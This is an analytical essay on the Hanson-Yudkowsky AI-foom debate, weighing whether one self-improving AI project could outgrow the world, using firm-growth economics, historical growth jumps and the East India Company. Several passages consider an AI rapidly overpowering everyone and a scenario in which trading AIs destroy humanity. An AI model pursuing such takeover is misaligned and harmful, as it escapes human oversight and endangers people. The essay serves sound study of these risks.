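# Limits to firm growth and Robin Hanson's case against a runaway AI project

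## Hanson's argument in 2008

In the AI-foom debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether machine intelligence would arrive suddenly in one place or across the whole economy. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities, caused by the AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky thought a single project could foom and overtake the rest of the world, but Hanson thought this very unlikely. Much of his case comes from treating the project as a kind of firm that needs suppliers, leaks its discoveries and has rivals close behind.

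Hanson teaches at George Mason University and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the university's profile *Robin D. Hanson*. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on how to build advanced AI safely. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about the systematic mistakes people make (Alignment Forum, *Overcoming Bias*). They argued there from June to December 2008 (Hanson, *Debating Yudkowsky*, 2011). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments, and the transcript of a live debate they held in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street.

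In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in "The Weak Inside View", Hanson projected that the world economy would double every week to every month after the next big economic transition. (Yudkowsky puts the current doubling time at about sixteen years.) That would be a global takeoff, in which many projects and the wider economy share a jump in growth. Hanson doubted that there would be a local takeoff, in which the jump stays inside one project and that project overtakes everyone else.

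In "Setting the Stage", a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. Yudkowsky seemed to him to put it above 10%, but this is Hanson's reading of his opponent and deserves some caution. Hanson also expected the first machine intelligences to be ems, computer models of particular scanned human brains, rather than hand-coded AIs. So part of the gap between the two estimates, probably a small part, comes from different guesses about which technology arrives first rather than about how far a leader can pull ahead.

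### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began his argument with a business plan in "Fund UberTool?". People use some tools to improve others, and this can happen in a circle, with A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and C helping to improve A. If the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole set may improve very quickly for a while, but such bursts usually end soon. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history have had effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

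UberTool Corp is an imaginary company whose founders think they have found the right circle. They plan to spend millions of dollars improving their tools by going around it. They may sell a few minor patents along the way, but they will keep the main improvements secret and use them to make their own toolmakers more productive. They will stay hidden until their costs are so low that they could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist and to consider what it would take to believe that this plan had even a tiny chance.

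The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart's 1962 paper, "Augmenting Human Intellect", proposed using computers to build such a rapidly improving set of tools. He then led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. His team had as good a head start as anyone on the most powerful invention of the century. But according to Hanson's "Friendly Teams", Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, having displaced almost nothing.

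Hanson thinks Engelbart had enough big ideas. He doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. A closed team cuts itself off from that community. Hanson then asks why, if the UberTool plan is not credible, anyone should believe the same plan with an AI in place of the toolmakers.

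Engelbart's story is suggestive, but it is weak evidence on its own because it concerns only one team, and Hanson gives an impression of that team's productivity rather than a measurement. The team also lacked the money to continue, so we don't know what ten more years of toolmaking would have done. Engelbart never suggested that his group might take over the world, and Yudkowsky thought it bizarre to compare the computer mouse with a mind that redesigns itself.

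### What holds a leader back

Hanson gives his most general reason for expecting isolated projects to do badly in "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that he brought back during the debate. He thinks futurists keep imagining autarky, or self-sufficiency, because people still picture their ideal community as a small tribe that makes everything it needs. His examples include space colonies that produce nearly all their own materials and energy, and nanotechnology plants that pack an entire manufacturing process into one device. He points out that self-sufficient colonies would be easier to build in Antarctica or under the sea than in space, but hardly anyone wants to build them there.

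Hanson sees a local takeoff as one more such dream. It requires that progress in the group's own field depend only on advances in that field, which the group can keep producing at will, and that this progress be enough to take over everything else. Hanson grants that small isolated groups are getting more capable, but so are small groups that trade with the rest of the world, and they remain far ahead.

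A project that does trade leaks its discoveries to others through staff moves, copying, publication or theft. Shared standards make this leakage worse for the leader, because one group's improvement then fits into another group's product. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson observes that new technologies first appear in a great variety of designs and then converge on a common one, after which competitors work on small variations. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share enough standards to pool what they learn.

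"Emulations Go Foom" gives Hanson's fullest account of how such a race might go, with brain emulations, or ems, as the product. When an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expects the first group to get a working em to be hardly more than a year ahead. That group then has to make ems cheap, satisfy regulators and find customers, which takes months or years. The lead may change hands at every stage, so the first group with a working em may not be the first to sell one or to reach really low costs. The leader might make trillions of dollars without being in a position to take over the world.

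Hanson assumes no strong world government and no powerful cartel. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, replied that copies of one loyal person would make an unusually cohesive cartel, but Hanson doubted that early ems would cooperate that well. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson also concedes that a group that made the last modelling breakthrough when computers were already very cheap could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked.

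How big a lead gets therefore depends on circumstances, and in "Friendliness Factors" Hanson tries to list them. He imagines several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone and asks what determines how much better the best one will be. These are most of his answers:

| Condition | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with very unequal resources | Widens it |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Widens it |
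| Seizing and defending a resource costs much less than the resource is worth | Widens it, since the first to grab gains more |
| Competitors work longer or spend more before the result counts | Widens it |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices, not many small ones | Widens it |
| Laws stop competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Widens it |
| Firms need inputs from each other | Narrows it, since suppliers share in the winner's gains |
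| Information about rivals' work leaks | Narrows it, since others copy the best |
| Competitors share standards | Narrows it, since leaks become easier to use |
| Antitrust rules limit how much a few can win | Narrows it |
| Competitors can adapt to different niches | Narrows it, since all may survive |
| There are many competitors | Narrows the gap to second place, widens the gap to the average |

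Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own. The important one was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this and the way past wins help with future ones explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers. The two agreed fairly well about what produces a runaway leader, but disagreed about where a self-improving AI would fall in the table. The list alone can't resolve that disagreement.

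### Humans, farming and industry

Hanson looks for evidence of where it would fall in the three occasions when growth sped up most: the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. At Jane Street he said each raised the growth rate a hundredfold or more within a very short time. He thinks any precedent for a sudden AI takeoff would be one of these three.

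The first movers fared very differently in the three cases. Humans displaced their nearest competitors almost completely. In 2011 Hanson estimated that farming was closer to an even split between early farmers spreading out and taking territory and other peoples copying and interbreeding with them. With industry, Edinburgh gained something from being early but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, but its regions depended on each other and on a large surrounding economy, and outsiders could copy them.

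Hanson again explains this by the leakage of information. A hunter could learn to farm by watching the neighbours, but a chimpanzee could not learn from a human how to be human. He wrote in "Friendliness Factors" that information had become much leakier, partly because people shared more standards, and that this "seems to bode well for our future".

The pattern partly supports Hanson. The big drop in the winners' advantage comes between humans and farming. It is much less clear from his account that industry was more equal than farming, given how far northern Europe got, so very few cases support a steady trend towards equality. The choice of cases is also debatable, and Yudkowsky disputed it. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the long series of growth modes failed to continue roughly as before, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

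Whether Hanson's argument applies to AI depends on what kind of barrier will separate one AI project from another. In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson says he expects worldwide jumps unless the new barriers to sharing information are closer to the human-chimp barrier than to the barriers around farming and industry, and this condition is probably the most important part of his case.

### Sixty doublings in a week

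Near the end of the debate Hanson tried to state how large a jump Yudkowsky was asking people to believe in. In "What Core Argument?", he takes the claim to be that an AI could go within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guesses that this means over twenty orders of magnitude of growth in capability, "or sixty doublings". A week has 168 hours, so sixty doublings come to one every 2.8 hours. (Hanson is rounding. Twenty orders of magnitude is closer to sixty-six doublings, or one every two and a half hours.)

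Hanson measures an AI's size by its total capacity to do things, something like economic product. The world has about 10^10 people, so an AI that could overpower it must have about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one human. The other ten orders of magnitude in his estimate must come from the AI starting out far less capable than a human. That half of the estimate is uncertain because Hanson does not say how he would measure an AI's capacity at the start.

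Yudkowsky replied in a comment that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by two to six orders of magnitude of improvement (about seven to twenty doublings) before it reached nanotechnology, and some more after that. This is a much milder claim than the one Hanson was attacking, although it still has one project outrunning everybody else.

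The faster projects grow, the greater the advantage a given lead provides. In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson says the key issues arise because the proposed timescale is so much shorter than the usual lead and reaction times of teams. At one doubling every sixteen years, a competitor with a one-year lead is about 4% ahead. At one doubling every 2.8 hours, a project with a one-day lead is nearly 400 times as capable as the next one, and leaks that take months to spread come too late to help competitors. Even at Hanson's own forecast of a doubling every month, a project that grew by itself and had a one-year lead would be some 4,000 times ahead. He avoids this result because he expects an entire economy of firms that buy from each other to double every month, not a single project growing alone.

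He also asks where so many doublings could come from. In "Wrapping Up", he supposes that AI researchers find twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness. Together they would make the system about a million times as powerful, which he calls nowhere near enough. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, meaning the many particular things a system knows, and developers share that content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

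### The premises and the conclusion

Hanson never set his argument out in numbered steps. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. (Stated) Effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.
2. (Stated) Advances in each part of the economy depend on advances elsewhere, so a small isolated group is far less capable than a small group that trades.
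3. (Stated) Information leaks between competing projects, and shared standards help rivals to use it.
4. (Reconstruction) An AI project therefore has two options, both bad. If it closes itself off, it improves slowly; if it opens up, it cannot keep a long lead.
5. (Stated) In earlier jumps in growth, the first movers' advantage was overwhelming only where information could hardly cross to anyone else. Farmers and industrialists leaked, and had far smaller leads.
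6. (Stated as a condition) The barriers between AI projects will be more like those around farming and industry than like the one between humans and chimpanzees.
7. (Reconstruction) UberTool and Engelbart's team belong to the right reference class for a self-improving AI, that is, the set of past cases to use in judging how likely it is to succeed.

Hanson concludes that growth may speed up enormously, but that the jump will probably be worldwide. He thinks a single AI is very unlikely to suddenly overpower everyone else.

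Hanson does not mention diseconomies of scale, costs per unit that rise as an organisation grows, in "Fund UberTool?", "Shared AI Wins" or "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", though they would be an obvious objection to UberTool. In the last of these he says that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, but this concerns how rarely ventures grow that much, not why large firms slow down. Yudkowsky mentioned "organizational scaling" in a comment under that post, to argue that a single mind would escape it. Hanson replied that people grab the low-hanging fruit first, a kind of diminishing returns that would affect a small firm as much as a big one.

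By 2011 Hanson was, if anything, leaning toward the view that size helps growth. He told the Jane Street audience that large nations and cities like New York can grow larger because they start out large. His case against the AI project rests on its being small and isolated. A record of how often any small firm has outgrown everyone around it would therefore bear directly on his argument, whereas figures showing that big firms grow slowly would support a premise he didn't use.

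## What is known about the size and growth of firms

No firm has come close to outgrowing the world economy, so the factual premise behind Hanson's comparison is correct. Why this is so is less settled. Some possible causes, such as copying by rivals, would hold back almost any project. Others come from the difficulty of managing many people, and a project that needed few people might avoid that difficulty.

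### Why a firm might stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when people could buy everything they need from each other. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of those contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. Coase then asked why, if firms save these costs, "one big firm" doesn't carry out all production.

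Coase gave three possible reasons why firms stop growing. The cost of organising one more activity may rise as a firm takes on more of them. Its managers may get worse at putting people and equipment where they are most useful. It may also have to pay more for staff who would rather work for a small firm. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction costs as much as carrying it out in the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms by making distant operations easier to manage, though he noted that it would shrink them if it cut the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising. He measured none of this, so his account assumes that the cost of organising rises.

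Edith Penrose's 1959 theory concerns how fast a firm can grow much more than how big it can get. She had spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, an American chemicals maker (Langlois 2024, *Edith Penrose*). New managers become fully useful only after working with the existing ones, who must take time from their own work to train them. A firm that expands faster than its people can gain this shared experience becomes less efficient, according to Mahoney's summary (2009, *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*). Once the new managers have learned the job, the firm can expand again. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* found some support for this among Japanese firms entering US industries. Rapid expansion in one period lowered growth in the next where much of the necessary knowledge was hard to write down.

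Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that firms lose control as they add layers of management, because people distort instructions and information each time they pass them on. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes him on an experiment in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a cat. Williamson used *a* for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. In a firm with *n* layers, an instruction goes through *n* − 1 handovers, so the fraction that reaches the bottom is *a*^(*n* − 1). If each handover preserves 90% of the intent, 53% survives six handovers (0.9^6).

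This limit is milder than it sounds. Suppose each manager supervises ten people. A firm with six handovers has a million workers at the bottom, who do the useful work of about 531,000 perfectly directed ones. A firm with five handovers has 100,000 workers, who do the work of about 59,000. A tenfold increase in workers therefore multiplies output by only nine. Any advantage of scale that made workers 11% more productive for each tenfold expansion would cancel the loss.

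Other economists doubted that the losses must accumulate. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that monitoring could correct errors, and Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued that control loss would not limit size if employees couldn't tell when a supervisor was checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, the first because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. This seems hasty, because a chief executive can write to every employee at once, or visit a factory to see how an order was carried out, without the message passing through six people.

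In *Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (1997) reviewed this literature and concluded that large firms have significant disadvantages, but that nobody had quantified them coherently.

### Gibrat's law and the spread of firm sizes

If costs rose steeply beyond some size, large firms should grow more slowly than small ones, and firms should cluster below that size. The usual benchmark is Gibrat's law, the hypothesis that a firm's expected growth rate does not depend on its size. Under this law, a firm with 100,000 employees has the same expected percentage growth as one with 100.

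The law is hard to test because small firms that shrink often close, leaving researchers with the small firms that did well. Hall (1986), in *The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, corrected for this and still rejected the law for firms of all sizes, though only weakly. Among firms that survive, small ones usually grow faster, but *Size and The Growth of Firms* (1965) found that large firms grew significantly faster in the preceding decade. Neither departure from the law suggests a particular size at which firms stop growing.

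Firms' growth rates also vary widely around the average. *The Growth of Business Firms* (2007) describes their distribution as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme growth and collapse are both more common than a bell curve would predict. Amaral (2001) reports that growth rates vary less among larger organisations, following a power law, and that the same mathematical form fits firms and the GDP of whole countries. Extreme growth therefore occurs mostly in small firms, where it has little effect on anyone else.

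The distribution of firm sizes gives a second test. Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used 1997 Census counts covering about 5.5 million American firms. Under a Zipf distribution, the chance that a firm is larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so firms with at least 1,000 employees are ten times as common as firms with at least 10,000. Axtell sorted firms with employees into size classes, each three times as wide as the one before, and plotted the counts on logarithmic scales. The fitted line had a slope of −1.008, with a standard error of 0.040, where an exact Zipf distribution would give −1. Using revenue instead of employees gave −1.039.

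A Zipf distribution has no typical size and no ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp limit on what managers can handle. But the largest firms fit the distribution less well. Axtell's counts include 7,408 firms with at least 1,094 employees. If the pattern held, about 30 of them would have had more than 265,720 employees, but only six did. This may mean that very large workforces are hard to run, but it is a small number of firms in one country in one year.

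Direct estimates of returns to scale measure how much output rises when a producer increases all its inputs together. Susanto Basu and John Fernald, in *Returns to Scale in U.S. Production* (1997), found that a typical American industry had constant or slightly decreasing returns. Williamson's mechanism could be operating even where measured returns are this close to constant. In the example with ten subordinates per manager and 90% of intent surviving each handover, a 10% larger workforce produces about 9.5% more, and only very good data could distinguish that from constant returns.

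### Concentration and turnover at the top

Large US firms have also grown relative to smaller ones over the past century. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used US tax statistics to measure concentration, the largest businesses' share of assets or sales. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Concentration rose more in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and more in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

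Large firms have gained a lot as a group, but no single firm has pulled away from the others. The top 1% of US corporations in 2010 was some 58,000 firms out of about 5.8 million. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only a few giants, such as the top twenty, tend to find weaker trends. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Canbäck, who thought large firms were not becoming more important and estimated that the 200 largest nonfinancial companies' share of nonfinancial assets had fallen from about 57% in 1933 to 40% in 1994.

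Chen (2026), in *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms*, finds that very large firms become more common as countries develop. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, found that sales became more concentrated in ten market economies over the past century, while the concentration of employment stayed stable in most of them. Large firms have often increased their sales without a matching increase in staff, so if firm size has a natural limit, it is more likely to be a limit on employees than on sales.

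Individual companies do not stay among the largest for long. Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025), in *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, traced the origins of the largest American manufacturing and mining companies in 1917, 1955 and 2018. Only 21% of the companies on the 1955 list were still there in 2018, and another 21% survived inside companies that had acquired them. Yet on all three lists the founding dates cluster between 1880 and 1920. Many of the firms founded in those years took decades to become that large. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 dated from that period, but only 50 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955.

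Ma and colleagues explain this with a model in which a new technology suddenly makes large-scale production cheaper, and firms then get better with practice. A modest advantage from learning is enough to keep that generation among the leading firms for a century, while ordinary fluctuations keep changing which of its members lead. They found no such generation in retail and wholesale, where, according to the model, firms appear not to learn from their own practice, perhaps because competitors can imitate each other more easily. The findings fit Hanson's case fairly well, since a burst of new technology gave a whole cohort of firms a lasting advantage over outsiders, but members of the cohort continued to overtake each other.

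Overall, the data don't show strong diseconomies of scale. They are more consistent with roughly constant returns to scale, with growth limited mainly by competitors and imitators. Even so, having more people to manage could well make firms slightly less efficient.

### Why better producers don't take over

Competition works more slowly than this might suggest. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), found wider gaps in both countries. They estimated that allocating labour and capital across plants as efficiently as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50%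 in China and 40–60% in India.

Even in the United States, good plants take decades to grow. In *The Life Cycle of Plants in India and Mexico* (2014), Hsieh and Klenow report that the average 40-year-old American plant employs more than seven times as many people as a plant aged five or younger. Surviving plants in India and Mexico only roughly double in size over the same period.

This evidence partly weakens and partly supports Hanson's case. If rivals could easily copy the best plants, productivity gaps of two to one should not be normal, so useful knowledge seems to spread more slowly than his argument suggests. Some of the measured gap reflects differences in prices and quality, so the gap in knowledge is probably smaller. But a plant twice as productive as its weakest competitors does not take over the industry. It has to find customers, raise money and train staff, and its advantage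 may fade before it has finished.

### How long it would take to catch up with the world

Comparing a firm with the world economy requires knowing its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Revenue is misleading because it counts the same goods each time they change hands. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread for $5, their revenues add up to $8, but they have produced only $5 worth of bread, which is the amount GDP counts. Canbäck points out that when he wrote, four of the world's five largest companies by revenue were Japanese trading houses, which did very little production themselves.

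Walmart's share of world output is much smaller when measured by value added than by revenue. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 gives revenue of about $681 billion, or 0.6% of a world output of roughly $111 trillion. But Walmart paid about $512 billion for the goods it sold, which leaves around 0.15% of world output, and some of that went on electricity, advertising and other outside services. Saudi Aramco adds more value because it pumps its own oil, but even its total sales in 2024 were less than 0.5% of world output.

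A small firm can still catch up on paper if it grows fast enough. Let *s* be its size as a fraction of the world economy, *g* its annual growth rate and *w* the world's. The firm reaches parity when *s*(1 + *g*)^*t* = (1 + *w*)^*t*, which gives

years to parity = ln(1/*s*) / [ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *w*)].

A firm one-millionth the size of the world economy has value added of about $111 million today. Growing at 50% a year against the world's 3%, it would need about 37 years. Other growth rates give these results:

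| Annual growth of the firm | Years from one-millionth of world output | Years from 0.15% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 99 |
| 20% | 90 | 43 |
| 50% | 37 | 17 |
| 100% | 21 | 10 |

Many young firms grow by 50% in a good year, but it is hard to repeat that for 37 years. A firm with a 90% chance of growing that fast each year, whatever happened the year before, would have only about a 2% chance of doing so 37 times in a row. Firms that reach the top grow far more slowly. Kochen and Guntin (2025), in *The Origins of Top Firms*, found that firms that reach the top 1% by size start out eight times as large as the rest and grow six times more over their first two decades. If that means a sixfold gain relative to other firms, they grow about 9% a year faster.

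Walmart's sales grew by about 35% a year in the 1980s, 20% in the 1990s, 9% in the 2000s and 3% in the 2010s, not adjusted for inflation. A small retailer can grow by taking customers from other shops. Once it has most of the customers it can profitably serve, further growth has to come from those customers getting richer or from businesses it knows less well. Walmart's competitors have also had decades to study its warehouses.

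A firm that produced 6% of world output and grew by 50% in a year would add 3% to world output, as much as the whole world economy normally adds in a year. If it kept growing at that rate, either output in the rest of the economy would have to shrink or world growth would have to speed up. The firm's suppliers and customers would have to grow faster too in the second case, unless the firm could do without them.

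### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the hardest historical case for Hanson's argument, because it overpowered the people around it. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and for about 150 years it was mainly a trading company with some fortified ports. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for soldiers, most of them Indian, who won it more territory to tax. By 1818 it had defeated the Marathas, and in 1849, after two hard wars against the Sikh Empire, it annexed the Punjab.

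This looks more like UberTool's circle of improvement than anything Engelbart's team achieved. The Company's rivals, including the Marathas and the kingdom of Mysore, copied it by hiring European officers and training infantry in the European style, and Mysore destroyed a Company force at Pollilur in 1780. This leakage of military methods made the conquest slower and more expensive, but the Company still defeated both states.

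The East India Company's monopoly covered only English trade with Asia, and in Ralph Davis's figures for 1700 to 1774, Asian goods make up only about a seventh of England's imports. The Company therefore can't have handled half of the world's trade in the eighteenth century, as popular accounts sometimes claim. Its territory is a better measure of how large it grew. Angus Maddison estimated that India produced about 16% of world output in 1820, but the Company did not rule all of India and took only part of what its subjects produced, so its own income was a much smaller share of world output.

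The Company was also far from self-sufficient. Its expansion took some ninety years after Plassey and relied on Indian soldiers, loans from Indian bankers, British warships and regiments, and a monopoly that the British state could withdraw. Its Indian rivals failed to contain it, but the British state remained stronger. When the Company ran short of money in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise how it governed. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858 after much of its Bengal army had rebelled.

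## Yudkowsky's replies and Hanson's answers, 2008 to 2013

Yudkowsky thought firms were a poor guide to a machine that could redesign its own mind, because every firm in this record, from the East India Company to Walmart, consisted of people with much the same brains. He develops this objection in most of his replies to Hanson. In his better answers, Hanson grants part of it and asks why such a machine's advantage would stay inside one project.

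### Which past events to compare

In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky argues that the right way to predict something depends on how well people know its causes. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one. People planning an ordinary project predict better by looking up how similar projects went, because they tend to be too optimistic about their own. Yudkowsky thinks past results stop being a safe guide when the underlying causes change, and that the most anyone can do then is reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

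Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons ran at the same speed throughout. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, he would expect faster progress, though he wouldn't say how much faster. He sees the same weakness in Hanson's series of growth jumps, since people with ordinary human brains brought about both farming and industry.

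Yudkowsky preferred precedents in which the thing doing the inventing was itself new, such as the first self-copying molecule and the rise of humans. "Surprised by Brains" is an imaginary argument set before human civilisation. A sceptic who has only ever seen evolution at work insists that early humans can't leave chimpanzees behind, because the two share 95% of their genes and will surely trade with each other. (The sceptic even cites Ricardo on comparative advantage.)

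Hanson tried to test the theory behind this in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He took Yudkowsky to predict that the largest jumps in growth came with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record. None matched the predicted largest jumps, and perhaps two matched the smaller ones. Farming also seems to have sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, and writing can't have caused that, since few early farmers could write. Yudkowsky replied that he felt somewhat overinterpreted, and that population is a bad measure of design. A wolf that burns 10% more energy to hunt 20% better can displace the other wolves and leave fewer wolves overall. This objection is fair, but it leaves little in his theory that anyone could check.

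Hanson gave his fullest answer in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), after Yudkowsky accused him of clinging to farming and industry as his "one true analogy". Hanson denied this and called past jumps in growth a useful but weak guide. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new factor. But he argued that many dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, and growth suddenly sped up and stayed faster only three times. He concluded that one more factor is unlikely to produce a foom, unless the economics of growth gives some reason to think this one is special.

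Hanson's count is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it sounds. If "many dozens" means fifty, three jumps in fifty is 6%. Only one of the three, the arrival of humans, left the first movers in almost complete control, which lowers the figure to 2%. This estimate is very rough, but it lies between the 1% that Hanson gave as his upper limit in 2008 and the 10% he attributed to Yudkowsky. It also treats all fifty factors alike, which Yudkowsky disputes.

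The rise of humans suggests that AIs could leave people behind, but it is much weaker evidence that one AI could leave the other AIs behind. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human can't install an improved piece of machine brain. Hanson replied by asking why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to other AIs. In a comment under "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky himself described a scenario in which many AI projects trade with each other, take off together and still destroy humanity.

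At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the motion that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against; afterwards, 32 voted for it and 33 against. Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such votes. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the result could have flipped without anyone changing sides.

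### Why people add up poorly

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky also argued that a thousand researchers are not equivalent to one researcher with a brain a thousand times as large, because people have to communicate in words. Each researcher has to put thoughts into sentences, and someone else has to stop working to listen. An AI, he argued, could enlarge itself by running the same mind on more hardware.

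One of Yudkowsky's examples is the chess game that Garry Kasparov played in 1999 against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won, though he later said he had been reading the other side's discussion board. Yudkowsky (2013) discusses the game in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a long report he offered as a more coherent successor to the debate. One commenter on *New report*, his post announcing the work, guessed that teams of up to five people scale fairly well and that the trouble starts somewhere around a hundred. Another pointed out that a new member of a 5,000-person team will spend most of the time on moves somebody else has already considered.

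If Yudkowsky is right, an AI project would escape one cause of diseconomies of scale, because it would have no chain of managers garbling each other's instructions and no new staff to train. The gain would depend on the work. In the earlier example of a firm with a million workers, removing the whole loss would not quite double useful output. For hard intellectual problems the gain could be much larger, because 50,000 chess players together played far less than 50,000 times as well as one.

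But every competing project that builds such an AI gets the same benefit, so better coordination doesn't by itself put any of them ahead. An AI that grows by adding processors also has to get them from a supplier, who can sell to its rivals too.

Hanson made the point about supply in the comments under "Dreams of Autarky". He expected automation to increase, but thought highly automated groups might still specialise and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations rather than sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending information costs almost nothing. That observation was reasonable in 2008 but is much weaker now, because people routinely send their hardest computing tasks to data centres full of specialised chips.

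Elsewhere in the debate, Hanson observed that breaking up conglomerates usually makes them more efficient, because their internal pricing is inflexible. This is good evidence that size has disadvantages for human organisations, but weak evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because he was describing a system that would run without humans.

### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves the very abilities it uses to improve itself. In "Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . .", Yudkowsky explains why this might produce a sudden change by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one. If *k* is 0.9994, one neutron leads to a total of

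1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) ≈ 1,667

neutrons, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The difference between the two values is tiny, and nothing in the reactor's earlier behaviour would have warned an observer who didn't understand neutrons.

For an AI, *k* would be roughly the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. In most familiar loops, *k* is well below one. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can also be run on itself. In Yudkowsky's example, where *k* is 0.2, the compiler gains 20% the first time, which lets it find a little more, for a total of 24%, then 24.8%, and it never gets past 25%. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could rewrite its own rules, including its rules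 for rewriting rules. It became champion of a space-fleet war game and then stopped improving.

Hanson thinks this usually happens, because people find the easy improvements first. Even in his own brain emulation scenario, he expects several orders of magnitude of easy savings followed by a long slog. He also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to a mind's design, when so many inventions make further inventions easier.

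Yudkowsky had complained that economists treat discovery as a black box. Hanson pointed him to a 1998 paper on "recombinant growth" by the economist Martin Weitzman, and Yudkowsky withdrew the complaint. In Weitzman's model, new ideas come from combining old ones, so the number of possible ideas explodes. This feedback loop doesn't produce explosive growth, because people can develop only as many ideas as they have the resources for.

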